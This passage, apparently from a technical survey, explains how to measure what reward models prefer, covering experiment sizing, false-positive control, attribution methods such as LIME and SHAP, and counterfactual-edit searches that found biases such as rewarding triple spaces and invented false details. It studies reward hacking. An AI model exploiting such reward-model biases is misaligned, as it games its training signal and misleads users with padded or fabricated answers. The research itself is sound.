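| Prompts | Versions per prompt | Standard error | Smallest average effect detectable at four standard errors |
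|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 0.50 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 160 | 0.12 | 0.47 points |
| 200 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.20 points |
| 1,600 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 points |

Increasing the number of prompts from 20 to 200 more than halves the error, but going from 200 to 1,600 helps much less, and each new prompt needs its own notes and its own wrong claim. If preparing a prompt takes c times as much work as producing and scoring one version, the best number of versions per prompt is (σ/τ)√c. In this example σ/τ is 4, so 16 versions per prompt is best when c is 16.

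The experimenter can estimate τ² from a small pilot that measures the effect separately on each of, say, 30 prompts. The estimate is the variance of the 30 results minus σ²/m. If the variance is 0.5 and σ²/m is 0.25, then τ² is about 0.25.

Effects are likely to differ between prompts. In *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select training data from responses to many different prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried to predict the scores of six reward models from the response text alone. They used four kinds of statistical model, with numerical summaries of the response's meaning, features of the text and its topic as inputs. These explained only 7% to 35% of the variance in scores on prompts that the statistical models had not seen. On HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, adjusting for length removed at most 12% of the variance in scores among responses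 to the same prompt.

They then scored each response under its own prompt and under other responses' prompts. Replacing the prompt with a random one lowered the average score by between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. Whether a response was paired with its own prompt mattered 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was. Most of what these models reward therefore depends on the prompt, so no list of the response's features can capture it.

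A feature can be harmful even if it explains little of the variance in scores. If few natural answers end with a compliment, compliments will explain little of the variance even if each one adds a full point, but a policy can add one to every answer. The *Poolwise* results concern whole scores, and the effect of an edit might vary less from prompt to prompt than the scores do. Still, the results make it risky to generalise from a handful of prompts.

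Rewording a prompt can't replace finding new ones. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paraphrased the prompts, differences between paraphrases accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores, so ten wordings of one question are closer to extra versions than to extra prompts.

Their data also show the value of giving each prompt its own average in the regression. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in each of the six models' scores. An experimenter who pooled such responses without accounting for the prompts would need roughly 1.5 to 2.8 times as many scores for the same precision.

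### False positives

Averaging noise always produces an image, even if the participant answered at random. *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers can easily read meaning into such an image, and that other people asked to rate it can make the same mistake.

Their remedy is a measure of how far the image departs from the base picture. Square the value of every pixel in the averaged noise, add up the squares and take the square root. Consistent answers select similar noise patterns, which reinforce one another and make this length greater. Random answers select unrelated patterns, which mostly cancel. Brinkman and colleagues simulate 10,000 participants who choose at random between the same stimuli, and calculate

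informational value = (observed length − median random length) / spread of the random lengths.

The spread is a version of the standard deviation that outliers barely affect. A value of the measure above 1.96 counts as evidence that the answers were not random. In simulations with 1,000 trials, purely random answers passed this threshold 4.8% of the time. The measure detected the non-random answers in 97.5% of simulations when 62.5% of the answers were random, but in only 10.6% when 87.5% were random. Shorter experiments were less sensitive. With half the answers random and a preference that involved the whole picture, the detection rate was 33% after 100 trials and 100% after 1,000.

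Brinkman and colleagues also applied the measure to real participants, who each made 1,000 choices about which face looked more male or more female. Only 68% of laboratory participants and 54% of online participants produced images that passed the threshold. So even after 1,000 trials on an easy category, about a third of the laboratory images and almost half of the online images were hard to distinguish from images produced by random choices. Images with higher values were more likely to come out the same when the participant repeated the task.

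With a reward model, the experimenter can make a similar comparison by shuffling the scores among the versions of each response and repeating the whole analysis, perhaps 10,000 times. Shuffling breaks any connection between the text and the score but keeps everything else. If the real weights are no larger overall than the shuffled ones, the experiment hasn't found anything. Because a reward model's scores are never random, an experiment with enough of them will nearly always pass this test. Passing shows that something in the text affects the score but doesn't identify what it is.

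Researchers use pixel tests and cluster tests to locate the signal in images. A pixel test suits a small, strong signal, and a cluster test suits a weaker one that covers a wide area. Both require choosing how much to smooth the image, and the cluster test also needs a threshold that determines cluster size. Text rarely has a natural equivalent of neighbouring pixels, so testing each unit or attribute separately makes more sense.

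Another kind of false positive can arise in studies with two phases, like the one on Moroccan faces, where a second group rates the average pictures. Albohn and colleagues cite evidence from Cone and colleagues that relying on group averages in this way inflates the false positive rate. Even if two groups of participants have the same mental image, their average pictures will differ a little by chance, and one may seem to smile. If 200 raters notice the smile and are counted as 200 independent pieces of evidence, the difference will be highly significant, although there are only two pictures. Lick and colleagues reduced this risk by having their raters judge separate pictures from all 36 students.

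An experimenter could make the same mistake with a reward model by combining all the results into one list of high-scoring phrases, then asking a hundred people whether the phrases sound flattering. Their agreement would show that this list sounds flattering, but not that another set of prompts would produce a similar list. The experimenter should make separate lists from separate groups of prompts and have people rate each one.

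Finally, testing more features produces more false positives. At a threshold of two standard errors, a feature with no effect passes about 4.6% of the time, so 300 such features would give about 14 false positives. At four standard errors the expected number is 0.02, which is why the earlier calculations used that threshold. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, the threshold is then about 3.8 standard errors for 300 features, 4.9 for all 44,850 pairs of features, and 5.9 for 15 million substitutions.

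The number of scores needed grows with z², so going from 300 tests to 15 million requires only about 2.5 times as many scores per test. The correction for multiple tests therefore accounts for a small part of the scores a large search needs. Most are needed because all the other features add noise and each feature is rare.

The design with eight attributes involves 36 tests, eight for the main effects and 28 for the pairs, so an effect must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lick and colleagues also corrected for 36 comparisons. The 700-trial bodies were significantly easier to judge than the 100-trial ones before the correction, but not after it.

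An experimenter with hundreds of candidate features can screen them on half the prompts with a lenient threshold, then test the best 20 on the other half. The second test has to correct for only 20 comparisons, so an effect must be about three standard errors from zero to pass. The second test also gives a less biased estimate of each effect. Features whose effects were overestimated by chance in the first half are more likely to make the list, and their measured effects will usually shrink on the new prompts.

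## How the results compare with attribution methods

Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input. Researchers developed several of the best-known ones between 2016 and 2018 to explain image and text classifiers. Some of these are classification images or bubbles experiments in different notation, with the same strengths and blind spots.

### Averaging gradients over noise

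The simplest attribution method is the gradient. For a picture, it gives a speckled map in which many of the highlighted pixels look random. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the speckle arises because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the picture. They moved in small steps from one picture to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed a great deal.

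Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the picture n times and average the gradients:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × sum of ∂r/∂x_i over the n noisy copies.

By Stein's lemma, the covariance between the noise at a pixel and the score is σ² times the average slope. If both methods use the same noise around the same picture, and enough of it, then

SmoothGrad map = classification image / σ².

The gradient version requires access to the network's parameters but needs far fewer samples. If the score is a weighted sum, a single gradient gives every weight exactly, while a covariance estimate needs many samples to average out the noise at all the other pixels. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 samples, whereas Borji and Lin used a million or more noisy images for their classification images.

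Another weakness of both methods is that their results depend on the amount of noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the noise's standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, though the ideal level varied from picture to picture. Noise this large pushes some pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures the resulting error by the probability of landing outside that range, and reports values as high as 12.6%. The problem is worse with text, because nearly all noisy embeddings fall between those of real tokens.

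A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a feature's strength runs from 0 to 1, and the score rises by 2 points as the strength goes from 0 to 0.5, then levels off. At full strength the slope is zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the input, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature. The slope is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the feature is credited with the full 2 points. The values for all the features add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline.

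Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black counts as 0, multiplying by the pixel values removes the ball from the map, and Bubbles misses it for the same reason. Smilkov and colleagues think the multiplication makes sense when the aim is to divide up the total score, because in a weighted sum each feature contributes its weight times its value.

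### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover a picture with many random masks and record the network's output for each. Write m_i = 1 when pixel i is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The importance of the pixel is

importance = average of (r × m_i) / average of m_i.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this score is the average output over the trials where the pixel is visible. If the output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this average is the bubbles formula. The practical details are also similar. Petsiuk and colleagues hide soft-edged patches instead of single pixels, partly because independent pixels would need more samples. One of their maps shows why a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The network recognised only the white sheep as sheep, and the evidence for "cow" came from a black one.

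The RISE formula needs a small correction for reward models. If each unit stays with probability p, independently of the others, then

importance = overall average score + (1 − p) × main effect.

RISE gives a piece with no effect the overall average score instead of zero. In the toy response, the correct answer, the list and the hedge are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. If each piece is present half the time, the average score is 1.5, and RISE gives the pieces 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Adding ten points to every score would raise these values to 12.5, 12 and 11.5 without changing the model's preferences. Subtracting the overall average from each value and dividing by 1 − p recovers the correct weights.

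LIME is two years older than RISE. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour in the neighbourhood of that input. For text, this usually means deleting random words, recording the output, and choosing the weights b that minimise

sum over versions of: closeness × (r − b₀ − b₁m₁ − b₂m₂ − …)².

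The closeness term gives more weight to versions with fewer deletions. If each deleted word divides that weight by nine, the fit gives the same answer as a bubbles experiment that keeps each word 90% of the time. LIME's usual weights also fall exponentially with distance, though not in exactly this form. Choosing how quickly they fall is therefore much like choosing how much of the response to hide, and it affects the results in the same way.

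LIME is also designed to produce explanations with few nonzero weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the procedure's sources of uncertainty. The random deletions are an obvious source, since two runs on the same response can give different weights. The earlier calculations of how many scores an experiment needs apply separately to each response someone wants to explain.

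### Banzhaf and Shapley values

If the closeness term is the same for every version and each unit stays half the time, the regression weight for a unit is its main effect. In symbols, it is the average of

r(S with unit i) − r(S)

over all sets S of the other units, with every set counting equally. Game theorists know this quantity as the Banzhaf value, after John Banzhaf, who proposed it in 1965 as a measure of voting power. So the sentence-deletion experiment described earlier, with a coin flip for each sentence, estimates Banzhaf values.

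The Shapley value, introduced in 1953, averages the same differences with other weights. If units are added to an empty response one at a time, a unit's Shapley value is the change in score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. The changes in any one order add up to the difference in score between the full and empty responses, so the Shapley values do too.

Shapley and Banzhaf values can both be expressed through main effects in a bubbles experiment. If each unit arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, then when one arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. A unit's Shapley value is therefore its main effect at keep rate p, averaged over all keep rates from 0 to 1. Its Banzhaf value is its main effect at a keep rate of one half.

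The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree for interactions between two units but differ for larger groups. Suppose an explanation has three steps and earns 3 points only if all of them are present. At keep rate p, a step matters only when the other two are visible, so its main effect is 3p². Each step's Banzhaf value is this effect at p = 0.5, which is 0.75, and its Shapley value is the average effect over p from 0 to 1, which is 1. The Banzhaf values add up to 2.25 points and the Shapley values to 3. Deleting any one step from the full response would lower the score by 3 points, so values measured that way would add up to 9.

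Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that LIME's regression gives exact Shapley values with the right closeness term. They called the method KernelSHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes it as a regression on masks that keep each unit half the time, with each mask weighted by

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where M is the number of units, k is the number kept, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of M. In a ten-sentence response, a version with one sentence missing gets 70 times the weight of a version with five missing. The full and empty responses get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match their scores exactly.

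*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's exponential ones and found that the choice of weights significantly changed how the method divided nonlinear effects among features. It also found that regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of feature orders, for example on a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 features.

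Shapley values suit tasks in which the shares must add up, such as dividing a response's reward among its tokens during training, as Cao and colleagues do. This property is less useful for finding out what a reward model prefers, and it makes the shares depend on the score of an empty response. If the full response scores 3 and an empty one scores −5, the sentences have to share 8 points, much of which may be a reward for writing anything at all.

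### Where the methods differ

The algebra makes these methods look more alike than they are in use. The table sets out the usual practice for each.

| Method | Responses covered | What replaces removed text | Needs gradients? | Can absent features appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised attributes | many | rewritten text | no | yes, if the experimenter adds them |
| Bubbles on text | one or many | a gap or filler | no | no |
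| SmoothGrad | one | nothing; noise shifts the embeddings | yes | only as directions between tokens |
| Integrated gradients | one | a baseline, approached gradually | yes | no, unless the baseline has them |
| RISE | one | a blank | no | no |
| LIME | one | a gap | no | no |
| KernelSHAP | one | a chosen baseline | no | no, unless the baseline has them |

The most important difference for studying preferences is that an attribution explains the score of one response, and a word's value can change completely in another. Averaging attributions over many responses comes closer to measuring a general preference, but only for features those responses contain. Each value also depends on the baseline, because it compares the original text with whatever replaces it.

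### Attribution on reward models

Oprea and Bâra (2026) applied SHAP and LIME in *Preference learning in shades of gray* to a reward model trained on a public set of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They also gave the model four measured features: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. With these, the best of ten models ranked 83% of pairs correctly, up from 72%. Toxicity helped most on its own. But although an improvement in accuracy shows that a feature carries useful information, it doesn't show how much the finished model's score depends on that feature.

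In one pair, a user says that getting drunk feels good. The preferred response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead, while the rejected one expresses pleasure that the user is enjoying alcohol. SHAP gave "alcohol" +0.72 in the preferred response, more than twice the value of any other word, but only +0.14 in the rejected one. LIME ranked "calm" first in the preferred response, slightly ahead of "alcohol". Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to a word's context, not just the word itself. The values fit this reading, but they come from a single pair. Listing "alcohol" as a word the model likes would be a poor summary of its preferences.

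The second pair is harder to interpret. Both responses suggest pranks on a schoolmate, and LIME gave a negative value to every word it listed. The most negative value was −0.0035 for "gullible" in the preferred response, compared with −0.0029 for "poop" in the rejected one. Oprea and Bâra suggest the model made this choice because tricking someone is less openly degrading than filling a locker with dog mess. That may be right, but the LIME values don't show it, since the most negative word is in the preferred response. The researchers also didn't edit the responses to test either explanation.

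#### Scores for partial responses

Another approach is to train a reward model whose scores are easier to break down. An ordinary reward model produces a score at every token, but developers train and use only the last one. The scores halfway through a response are nearly useless. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports that ordinary models chose the better of two half-finished responses only 48% to 60% of the time.

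Nikulkov adds two penalties to the usual training. One grows with the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other with the squared change in score from each token to the next. The average outcome is the best guess under a squared penalty, so the model learns to output the expected final score given the text so far. For the largest model, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same. Each token's attribution is the change in score at that token, and the changes add up to the final score.

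In Nikulkov's simplest example, the question was "What is the capital of Italy?" and the answer "Rome" scored highest. With "It is Rome", the score fell during "It is" and rose sharply at "Rome". Adding that Rome is known as the Eternal City lowered the score at first, but the score partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be true. "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia, scored lower than "Rome". These results suggest a preference for short, direct answers as well as correct ones.

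This kind of attribution credits tokens in reading order, whereas Shapley values average over all orders. If a response gives the same correct answer twice, the first copy tends to get all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally. The method also compares each token with the model's prediction of what comes next, so a perfectly predictable token gets no credit even if the response would be wrong without it. Its advantage is that it doesn't require removing tokens or replacing them with filler. The intermediate score serves as an estimate of the average over possible continuations, which is close to what Cao and colleagues considered the ideal way to score incomplete text.

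The expectations are only approximate. When an intermediate score was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so the model wasn't making full use of the text it had seen. The score also often jumped at the last token, because until then the response could still have added right or wrong information. The method also explains only reward models trained in this way, so someone who used it to learn what an existing model prefers would be studying a different model.

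#### Labelled features inside the model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, also build a new kind of reward model, called SARM. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a very large collection. The hope is that each feature will stand for one recognisable idea. SARM attaches this component halfway through a language model, discards the later layers, and computes

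score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where z is how active each feature is and w is its weight. The model is a linear observer of its own features, so anyone can read its template directly. A feature also has a weight when it is absent from the response, which avoids the main blind spot of bubbles.

The weights are exact, but the features are hard to interpret, and the computation that produces them from text is as complicated as in any other language model. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. A feature labelled as harmful advice has a negative weight, and its examples include instructions for deleting evidence of hacking. Other labels are less convincing. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", but an example of text that activates it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Someone who read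 only the label would think that the model rewards ethics, but part of the reward may be for a closing offer.

Zhang and colleagues tested one safety feature by multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores rose clearly for the preferred responses to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else, including the rejected responses to the same questions. Changing the weight must affect any response in which the feature is active, so the test is informative because it shows how selectively the feature was active. The design didn't reduce accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, against 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the autoencoder with a random starting point lowered SARM's score to 68.4.

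Features of this kind may not be stable. In 2025, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova rebuilt it in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) and found the published features difficult to replicate, whichever embedding model or settings they used. Many of their own features overlapped so much that the features' descriptions were nearly identical. To get distinct features, Verhoeven and colleagues had to also train the autoencoder to predict how well reward models ranked each pair with and without having trained on it.

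That autoencoder works on pairs of responses and isn't part of a reward model, so the difficulty doesn't directly count against SARM. It is still a good reason to train an autoencoder more than once and check that the same features appear each time. Verhoeven and colleagues also tested their descriptions by having a language model label 300 pairs according to each one, and they kept only the descriptions whose labels correlated significantly with the feature's activity. A similar test could show whether the "ethical considerations" feature tracks ethics.

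Elsewhere in the same paper, Verhoeven and colleagues applied SHAP to a substitute for the reward models, a small network trained to predict how reliably reward models ranked each pair. Its inputs were 84 measured features of the responses and information about the users and chatbots. The network explained between 33% and 63% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the quantity it predicted. SHAP divided the network's predictions among these inputs. The resulting values are a convenient summary of associations, as they acknowledge, but don't measure the effect of changing a response.

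### How to tell whether an attribution is right

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, for instance by whether the highlights fell on the object, because they say no ground truth exists. Judging by eye gives only weak evidence that a map is accurate. In Borji and Lin's experiments with handwritten digits, the maps that people could recognise were less accurate. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a network recognises a car partly by the road underneath it, a map that highlights the road is correct, even though it would score lower for missing the car.

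A better test is whether an attribution predicts the scores of edits that were not used to compute it. Kang and colleagues evaluated SPEX this way. The result depends on which edits the test uses, as the explanation with three steps shows. Over all eight combinations of steps, the regression behind the Banzhaf values explains 43% of the variance in scores. The Shapley values do worse than a constant prediction of the average score, because they predict 2 points for any version with two steps when the real score is 0. But they predict the full and empty responses perfectly, while the regression predicts 1.5 points for the full response instead of 3. Neither attribution is better in general. An experimenter should test on the kind of edit that matters, which for a reward model means changes that a policy could plausibly make.

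Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two other tests that are now common. The deletion test removes parts of the input from most to least important and measures how quickly the output falls. The insertion test adds them to an empty picture in the same order and measures how quickly the output rises. In the toy response worth 3 points, deleting the correct answer first, then the list, then the hedge gives scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The opposite order gives 3, 3, 2 and 0, so the first ranking is better because the score falls faster. Both tests check only the order of the parts, so an attribution that gave the correct answer 200 points instead of 2 would do just as well.

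The main objection is that the tests share masking artefacts with the methods they evaluate. Suppose blanking a verb lowers the score by 1 point because it breaks the sentence, while the word "excellent" adds 0.4 points. A method that blanks words will rank the verb first. A deletion test that also blanks words will then find a large drop, apparently confirming the ranking, even if swapping the verb for a synonym wouldn't change the score.

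Petsiuk and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They note that uncovering an oval patch on a plain background can lead a classifier to label the picture a balloon, so their insertion test starts from a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges around the added regions. They kept plain grey for the deletion test because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They treated every method the same way, but the deletion test still favours RISE, because RISE works by darkening parts of the picture and the test blanks parts out.

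Text can't be blurred the way an image can, but an experimenter can compute attributions with one kind of edit and test them with another. If attributions computed by deleting sentences also predict how the reward changes when a language model rewrites those sentences, gaps in the text can't explain their success. If they don't, they may still correctly describe how the reward model scores text with missing sentences, but a policy rarely writes such text.

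An experimenter can also create a ground truth by adding 1 point to a reward model's score whenever a response contains a certain phrase, then checking whether each method finds the phrase and gives it about 1 point. SARM allows a harder test, in which the experimenter changes the weight of one internal feature and gives another researcher only the scores from before and after. A method that can't detect a planted preference of known size is unlikely to be reliable for preferences that weren't planted.

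## Testing named features with edited responses

Researchers can directly test whether a reward model gives higher scores to responses with a certain feature by adding that feature to a response, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the score rises. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, which means they are meant to differ only in that feature. Of the experiments run on reward models, these come closest to reverse correlation. The main difference is that they require a candidate feature in advance, which recent studies use a language model to propose.

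### Measuring the effect of one feature

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the bias strength of a feature A as

R(A) = average of [r(x, response with A) − r(x, response without A)],

taken over many prompts x and several pairs per prompt. A bias strength of 1 point corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the version with the feature. A large value isn't a fault in itself, since a reward model ought to give higher scores to correct answers. Wang and colleagues therefore also show each pair to a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and record how often it prefers the version with the feature. They call the feature a bias if R(A) is above zero and the judge prefers it less than 50% of the time.

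They considered a definition without editing, which compares scores between a policy's responses that happen to have the feature and those that don't. They rejected it because rare features would hardly ever appear in a sample.

To make each pair, a language model adds the feature to a sampled response, with instructions to edit as little as possible and keep the length, style and tone. Wang and colleagues use three rewriters from different developers (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), because a preference that appears with all three is less likely to be an artifact of one rewriter. To save money, they use the original response as the version without the feature, so only one text in each pair has been through a rewriter. Reber and colleagues designed their double rewrites to solve this problem.

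This shortcut also weakens the measured effect of any feature that some originals already have. One tested feature was praise for "vigilance" in replies to people who believe a conspiracy theory. A third of the original replies already contained it, so the rewriter could add it to only the other two thirds. The measured effect is therefore probably about two thirds of the real one.

To check the edits, Wang and colleagues showed a language model pairs of responses and asked it to guess which feature the rewriter had added. A second model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right. The intended change was therefore usually the most noticeable one, but a reward model could still react to a smaller change that the first model didn't mention.

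### Searching for features that nobody has named

The definition works for any feature that a person can describe, so the harder task is to come up with the right descriptions. Wang and colleagues automate this with an evolutionary search, which they run separately for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests for medical advice:

1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
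2. A language model looks at several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that go with high scores. The researchers reverse the scores that it sees, so that it looks for faults in the answers that the reward model actually liked. They also don't mention reward models, in case it simply recites known biases.
3. A rewriter adds each of 64 proposed features to a small batch of answers, and the researchers measure the effect on the score and on the judge.
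4. The search keeps the 16 features that best combine a high score with a low opinion from the judge. A language model then writes four variations on each, and the tests start again.
5. After five rounds of tests, up to ten features go on to new prompts and all three rewriters. A feature survives if both the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

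Each search covers 320 features in total. Wang and colleagues got worse results when they spread the same number over three rounds or tested them all in one. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any surviving features, so the evidence that evolution works better than a single large batch is weak.

The division into topics has better support. In a preliminary test, of seven kinds of formatting added to answers to 512 varied prompts, only bold text raised the score from Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists also raised the score strongly. An experimenter who used only the varied prompts would have concluded that lists don't raise this model's scores.

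### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The researchers removed duplicates from the search results and kept only the candidates that people would find undesirable, which left 17 from 7 of the 20 topics. They tested these on prompts that the search had never used. To pass, a candidate had to show an effect with at least two of the three rewriters, with a p-value below 0.01 after correction for 17 tests. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

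The table shows six of the 17. The middle columns give the change in score, in points, with each rewriter.

| Added feature (topic) | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Judge prefers it | Passed both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words (politics) | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 2% | yes |
| Unsourced quotation from an official (made-up events) | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 13% | yes |
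| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed (conspiracy theories) | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 | 21% | yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence (conspiracy theories) | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | 33% | yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end (Python) | +0.96 | +0.93 | +0.88 | 50% | no |
| Long bullets instead of short ones (TikTok ideas) | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | 26% | no |

The last row shows why one rewriter isn't enough. With GPT-5 mini alone, long bullets would have been by far the largest bias in the study, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the effect almost disappears. GPT-5 mini also gave the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, about twice as many as expected by chance. A likely reason is that the search used only GPT-5 mini until the final validation, so it tended to select features that GPT-5 mini happened to add in a way the reward model scored highly.

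"Hope this helps!" earned 3 points from the earlier toy reward model but earns a little under 1 point from the real one.

#### Triple spaces

The preference for triple spaces is the strangest result, and the search reached it by luck. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed typos as a feature. Adding typos lowered the score by 0.40 points, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Both stayed in the search, presumably because they lowered the score so much. The third variation was extra space between words, which raised the score by 0.91, and the fourth was triple spaces.

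Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect was positive on 13 and negative on 7. It ranged from +2.37 points for replies to believers in conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, with Python questions at −2.20. The average over the 20 topics is 0.07 points, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that spacing has almost no effect on the model's scores. The standard deviation between topics is 1.6 points, three times the variation between prompts assumed in the earlier calculations of how many responses to score.

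Neither deleting sentences nor the eight-attribute design would have turned up this preference, because neither changes the spacing.

#### Invented details

For questions about events that never happened, the narrow feature that the search returned was an unsourced quotation from a named official. In one pair, the original reply said that it couldn't provide information about specific newspaper articles. The edited reply added that the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said "That's false."

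The researchers suspected this was one case of a wider preference. Before looking at the test results, they wrote a more general feature by hand, namely specific false details about the event that aren't obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 ± 0.51 points, but the judge preferred the responses containing them only 16% of the time. The increase is about twice the effect of the quotation and corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of the invented details. The search's descriptions are therefore better treated as leads than as final answers.

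### How much does such a search miss?

The search found no biases in 13 of the 20 topics. Either the reward model has none there or the search missed them. Planting preferences, as described earlier, can show how much a search misses.

Wang and colleagues took an ordinary reward model and raised its score by a fixed amount b whenever a response had a chosen feature. A second copy, with its score lowered by b for the same feature, served as the judge. They also added random noise to both scores to simulate everything else that might affect them. The three planted features were an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They then checked whether the planted feature was among those a language model proposed from scored samples in the first step of the search.

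The language model often proposed the feature, even when the noise was so strong that the feature barely affected the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model also proposes features that don't separate high scores from low ones. It may mention that some answers start with "Certainly" regardless of their scores. For obvious features this does no harm, since later tests discard wrong guesses. But high recall on "Certainly" is weak evidence of high recall on triple spaces, which a language model is unlikely to suggest unprompted.

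The share of sampled answers with the feature mattered more. The language model proposed the planted feature most often when a fair number of answers had it and a fair number lacked it. If no answer has a feature, the first step can't find it, and the search can reach it only by varying other features. Each setting had only ten trials, and the test covered only the first step, so it doesn't give a recall rate for the whole search.

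### Explaining one preference at a time

A bias strength is an average over many responses. He et al. instead start from a single pair of responses and look for behaviours that explain why one scored higher. Only 35% to 38% of the behaviours GPT-4o suggested passed both of their tests described earlier, adding the behaviour and removing it.

He and colleagues use these results to train a better explainer. A small language model first learns to imitate GPT-4o's suggestions. It proposes behaviours for 4,000 more pairs and is then trained to favour the kinds of suggestion that passed both tests over those that didn't. On new pairs, suggestions from the best explainer for each of three reward models passed both tests 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 19% to 23% for suggestions from a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity.

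These rates should be compared with a baseline. The tests count any change in the right direction, however small, so edits that moved the score up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. The true baseline may be higher, because almost any edit tends to improve a bad answer and spoil a good one. An experimenter could measure the baseline by making unrelated edits of the same size and counting how many pass.

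The edits can also change more than the named behaviour. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response confusingly suggested that cattle have wings but can't naturally fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but also supplied a clear correct answer that the response had lacked. Removing the direct answer from the start of the higher-scoring response is a cleaner test, because that response still said later that cattle can't fly. Its score fell from 7.1 to 5.8, so directness may be worth closer to 1.3 points than 2.7, at least for that response.

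He and colleagues also use the explainer to look for biases. They keep behaviours that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human annotators, and have GPT-5.5 sort and filter them. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this left six behaviours, including padding, repeating the user's details back, and adding a precise confidence range to seem credible.

To reduce such biases, they added each behaviour to responses that annotators rejected and trained the reward model to keep ranking these below the preferred responses. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, this raised the accuracy of RM-Mistral-7B from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases. The share was about 60% for the other two models. Accuracy on a general test changed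 by less than 2 percentage points for all three.

### Length, hedging and agreement

A third group of experiments tests features already suspected of biasing reward models, rather than searching for new ones. *One Bias After Another* does this for five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B. Most of its tests use questions with known answers, so it can measure how often a feature makes a reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

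To test length, the researchers collected correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had a language model pad the correct ones to an average of 477 words. To test hedging, they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". This edit is a fixed template, so there is no rewriter to introduce unintended changes. To test agreement, they edited the prompt instead of the response, adding a wrong answer that the user claims to believe. They counted only questions that the reward model scored correctly without the added answer.

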